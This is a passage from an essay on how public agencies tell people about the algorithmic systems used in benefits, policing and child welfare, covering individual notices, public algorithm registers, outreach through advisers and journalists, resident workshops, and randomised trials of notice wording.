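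The usual answer is to send individual notices only for uses that can affect someone's care, money or liberty, and to list the others on a web page. I think this is right, but an agency has an interest in calling its own software minor, so a regulator could decide which uses need a notice, or the agency could ask the people affected. By the standard of Yam and colleagues' respondents, a risk score that changes a patient's treatment needs an individual notice, while the case for appointment software is less clear.

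Notice fatigue is less of a concern for Joan, because she has to read a letter that stops her payment. A claimant who was paid without a review is harder to inform because she gets no decision letter. The agency would have to put the notice on the application form or a payment statement, where she could easily skip it. The people most likely to miss the notice would therefore be those who need it least urgently, which is tolerable unless their next score is high.

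Spoken notices are less dependable than printed ones, which do not rely on a busy officer's memory. In the Maryland study of body cameras, most victims did not hear the announcement that officers were supposed to make.

### What public registers contain

Britain's register consists of records that public bodies publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template. Each record has a short plain-language summary, followed by details of the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but it is voluntary for police forces and local councils. In January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

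DWP withholds even the version number from its record of the Advances model. By contrast, the Brighton Police Department's *FRS Accountability Report*, which Colorado law requires, names both the supplier of its face search, Rank One Computing, and the version of its algorithm. The risks of disclosure differ, because people work hard to defeat a fraud model, but a public body can evidently publish such details and keep using the software.

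The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. Municipalities as well as ministries publish entries, so residents can find systems that their own town uses. But parents in the scandal could not have learned from an entry that the model had selected them.

In the United States, federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. At the end of 2024 they listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The inventories leave out intelligence agencies and much military use. They also leave out state and local governments, which matters more to most people because those governments run most policing and administer many benefits. The Arkansas home-care algorithm, the Allegheny child welfare tool and Miami's face searches would not appear in them.

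Totals like these soon go out of date. They are also a poor measure of completeness, because nobody knows how many systems the registers should contain. If a register grows from 33 records to 330, it may now cover the software in use, or the number of unlisted systems may still be growing. An auditor could check by sampling a department's software contracts and counting how many have an entry.

The AI Act will add a European database where public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and they must not use any system that is not in the database. Entries for police, migration and border control will go into a restricted section that the public cannot see. Lawmakers also weakened the database in 2026. Developers who decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk must still register it and name the exemption, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons,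 so outsiders will find doubtful exemptions harder to spot.

### Who would read a register

A register can raise system awareness, but it contains no information about individuals. Joan could infer from an entry that her agency had scored her claim, but a suspect could not tell from the register whether police had run a face search on him.

Few claimants are likely to read the department's record. If 10,000 of the roughly one million people whom DWP's model profiles in a year did so, which would be an unusually large audience for a technical document, system awareness among the million would rise by at most one percentage point. The agency could publish the number of visits to each entry, which would put an upper limit on how many people learned something directly from it.

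Registers are more useful to people who read them on behalf of others. A welfare adviser who finds an entry can ask the right question in her next twenty cases, and a journalist can write a story that thousands read. These readers want details that the general public would skip, such as error rates and when the agency started using the system. A register written only in simple language would serve them badly and would probably attract few claimants anyway.

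A register can also give officials accurate information to pass on. A caseworker who does not think of her assessment tool as an algorithm might recognise its name in an entry, and could then answer a parent who asks about it.

### Advisers and journalists

News was the most common source of awareness in Allegheny County, and it probably did much to raise awareness of police facial recognition in Britain. Like a register, a news report about a system usually cannot identify who was affected. It may also lead people who were never scored to believe that they were.

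The Washington Post's investigation was an exception, because its reporters contacted arrested people or their lawyers. Most of them learned from the reporters what the police had failed to tell them. The newspaper's list also let Miami's chief public defender identify which of his clients to tell. Few newspapers could afford to do such work often.

Advisers such as Kevin De Liban in Arkansas can reach people when the information is useful. An agency could help by sending local advice services a page describing its software, along with the letters claimants receive and wording for a request for reasons. Advisers could then raise all four kinds of awareness in one conversation, though for personal awareness they would need the agency to confirm what happened in the client's case.

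Outreach through advisers would miss people who never seek advice, and they may well know the least. It therefore works best alongside a notice, which can tell people where to get help.

Campaign groups also obtain information that agencies do not volunteer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, has sued for records about an AI trial in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The group's page *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) argues that meaningful transparency is only the first step in limiting harm. The EFF's lawsuits can uncover facts, but others still have to tell patients.

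### Working with affected residents

Workshops can teach people far more about how a system behaves than a letter can. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study in Milwaukee with 39 residents, 14 technical experts and seven police staff. The researchers built an interactive map of robberies, thefts and car thefts reported between 2012 and 2017. It identified crime hotspots with a standard technique that in effect puts a small hill over each recorded crime, adds the hills together and marks the places where many overlap.

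Participants could change the width of the hills, their shape and the way the software measured distance. For the same crimes, wide hills merge into a few large hotspots, while narrow ones leave many small ones. Residents learned from this that the map gave estimates, which depended on the user's choices and the underlying data. They also used their knowledge of the city to interpret the map. The police staff, by contrast, often accepted the first map they saw.

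The residents then questioned whether such a tool served the public at all, and Haque and colleagues found similar challenges in earlier projects. In one, parents investigated by child welfare services joined social workers in workshops on software that predicts risk to children. Both groups had serious concerns about the models and wanted the agencies to tackle the underlying problems instead. In another, researchers used comic-style storyboards to discuss an algorithm for homeless services with county workers, service providers and homeless people. All three groups could comment usefully on what the system should predict and what data it should use.

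The Milwaukee study is evidence that people without technical training can understand and criticise an algorithmic system when they can see it work. It is weaker evidence on closing an awareness gap, because it measured how participants used a demonstration tool, not whether they knew what their own police force used, and its 39 participants are a tiny part of a city. An agency could hardly put a million claimants through workshops, but it could use a few to find out which parts of a draft notice people misunderstand.

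Colorado's compulsory public meetings are outreach on a larger scale. In October 2025 Biometric Update reported that police in Aurora would have to hold several meetings, keep a public comment period open for at least 90 days and get the city council's approval before they could use facial recognition. Residents who attend gain system awareness before the software affects anyone. People who already follow local politics are presumably the most likely to attend, so a department should count who came and advertise in places that people with recent arrests or court cases will see.

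### Testing a notice

An agency can find out whether a notice works by sending different versions to randomly chosen claimants. Joan's agency could send its current letter to a third of the claimants it reviews. Another third would get that letter with the vague sentence about automated tools added, and the rest would get it with the more specific sentences about their own case and their rights. Software fills in the letters, so varying them would cost little. The versions should otherwise be identical, and the staff who handle appeals should not know which one a claimant received.

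A few weeks later, the agency would ask a sample from each group whether it had used a computer program to assess their claim. Random assignment makes guessing much less of a problem than in an ordinary survey. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the shares who really know after the current and the new letter, and let *F* again be the rate at which people who don't know guess yes. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the shares who say yes, then

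*H*₂ − *H*₁ = (*k*₂ − *k*₁)(1 − *F*)

Suppose 15 per cent say yes after the current letter and 33 per cent after the specific one. If nobody guesses, the specific letter has raised personal awareness by 18 points. If a fifth of uninformed people guess yes, the increase is 0.18 / 0.80, or 22.5 points. The agency would reach much the same conclusion either way, without needing to find claimants whom the software had not scored.

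The necessary size depends on what the agency wants to detect. For a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a change from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a rise in yes answers from 15 to 25 per cent, the agency needs about 250 replies from each group. If only 37 per cent of people reply, as in Maryland, it would have to contact about 670 in each group. To detect a rise in appeals from 2 to 3 per cent, it needs about 3,800 claimants in each group, but it can count appeals in its own files without a survey.

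These invented results, for 4,000 claimants in each group, show why the agency should measure more than awareness.

| Result | Current letter | Vague sentence | Specific sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say a program assessed their claim (sample of 400) | 15% | 17% | 33% |
| Appeal | 80 | 83 | 124 |
| Win their appeal | 40 | 41 | 62 |
| Abandon their claim | 200 | 204 | 232 |

The specific sentences have led to 44 more appeals, while the vague one has achieved almost nothing. Half of the extra appeals succeeded, so the agency has corrected 22 decisions that people would otherwise have accepted. If none had succeeded, the letter might have encouraged hopeless cases, or the appeal process might be rejecting sound ones. Checking a sample of the files would help to show which.

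The 32 extra abandoned claims are harder to interpret, and could still be due to chance. If a larger trial confirmed the difference, the letter might have deterred some fraud but also frightened off some honest claimants. The agency would need to contact a sample of the people who abandoned their claims, ideally through an independent advice service, before deciding whether the letter did more good than harm. It could also run another round to test whether gentler wording keeps the extra appeals and loses fewer eligible claimants.

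The trial would leave some claimants with the old, uninformative letter, but they would be no worse off than they are now, and the agency could send them the better version when the trial ended. In the EU, leaving a group without any notice will become unlawful once the AI Act's duty to inform applies to the system. An agency introducing a listed high-risk system after December 2027 could still compare different wordings, which would be worthwhile because a vague sentence might satisfy the law and still leave most claimants unaware of the system.
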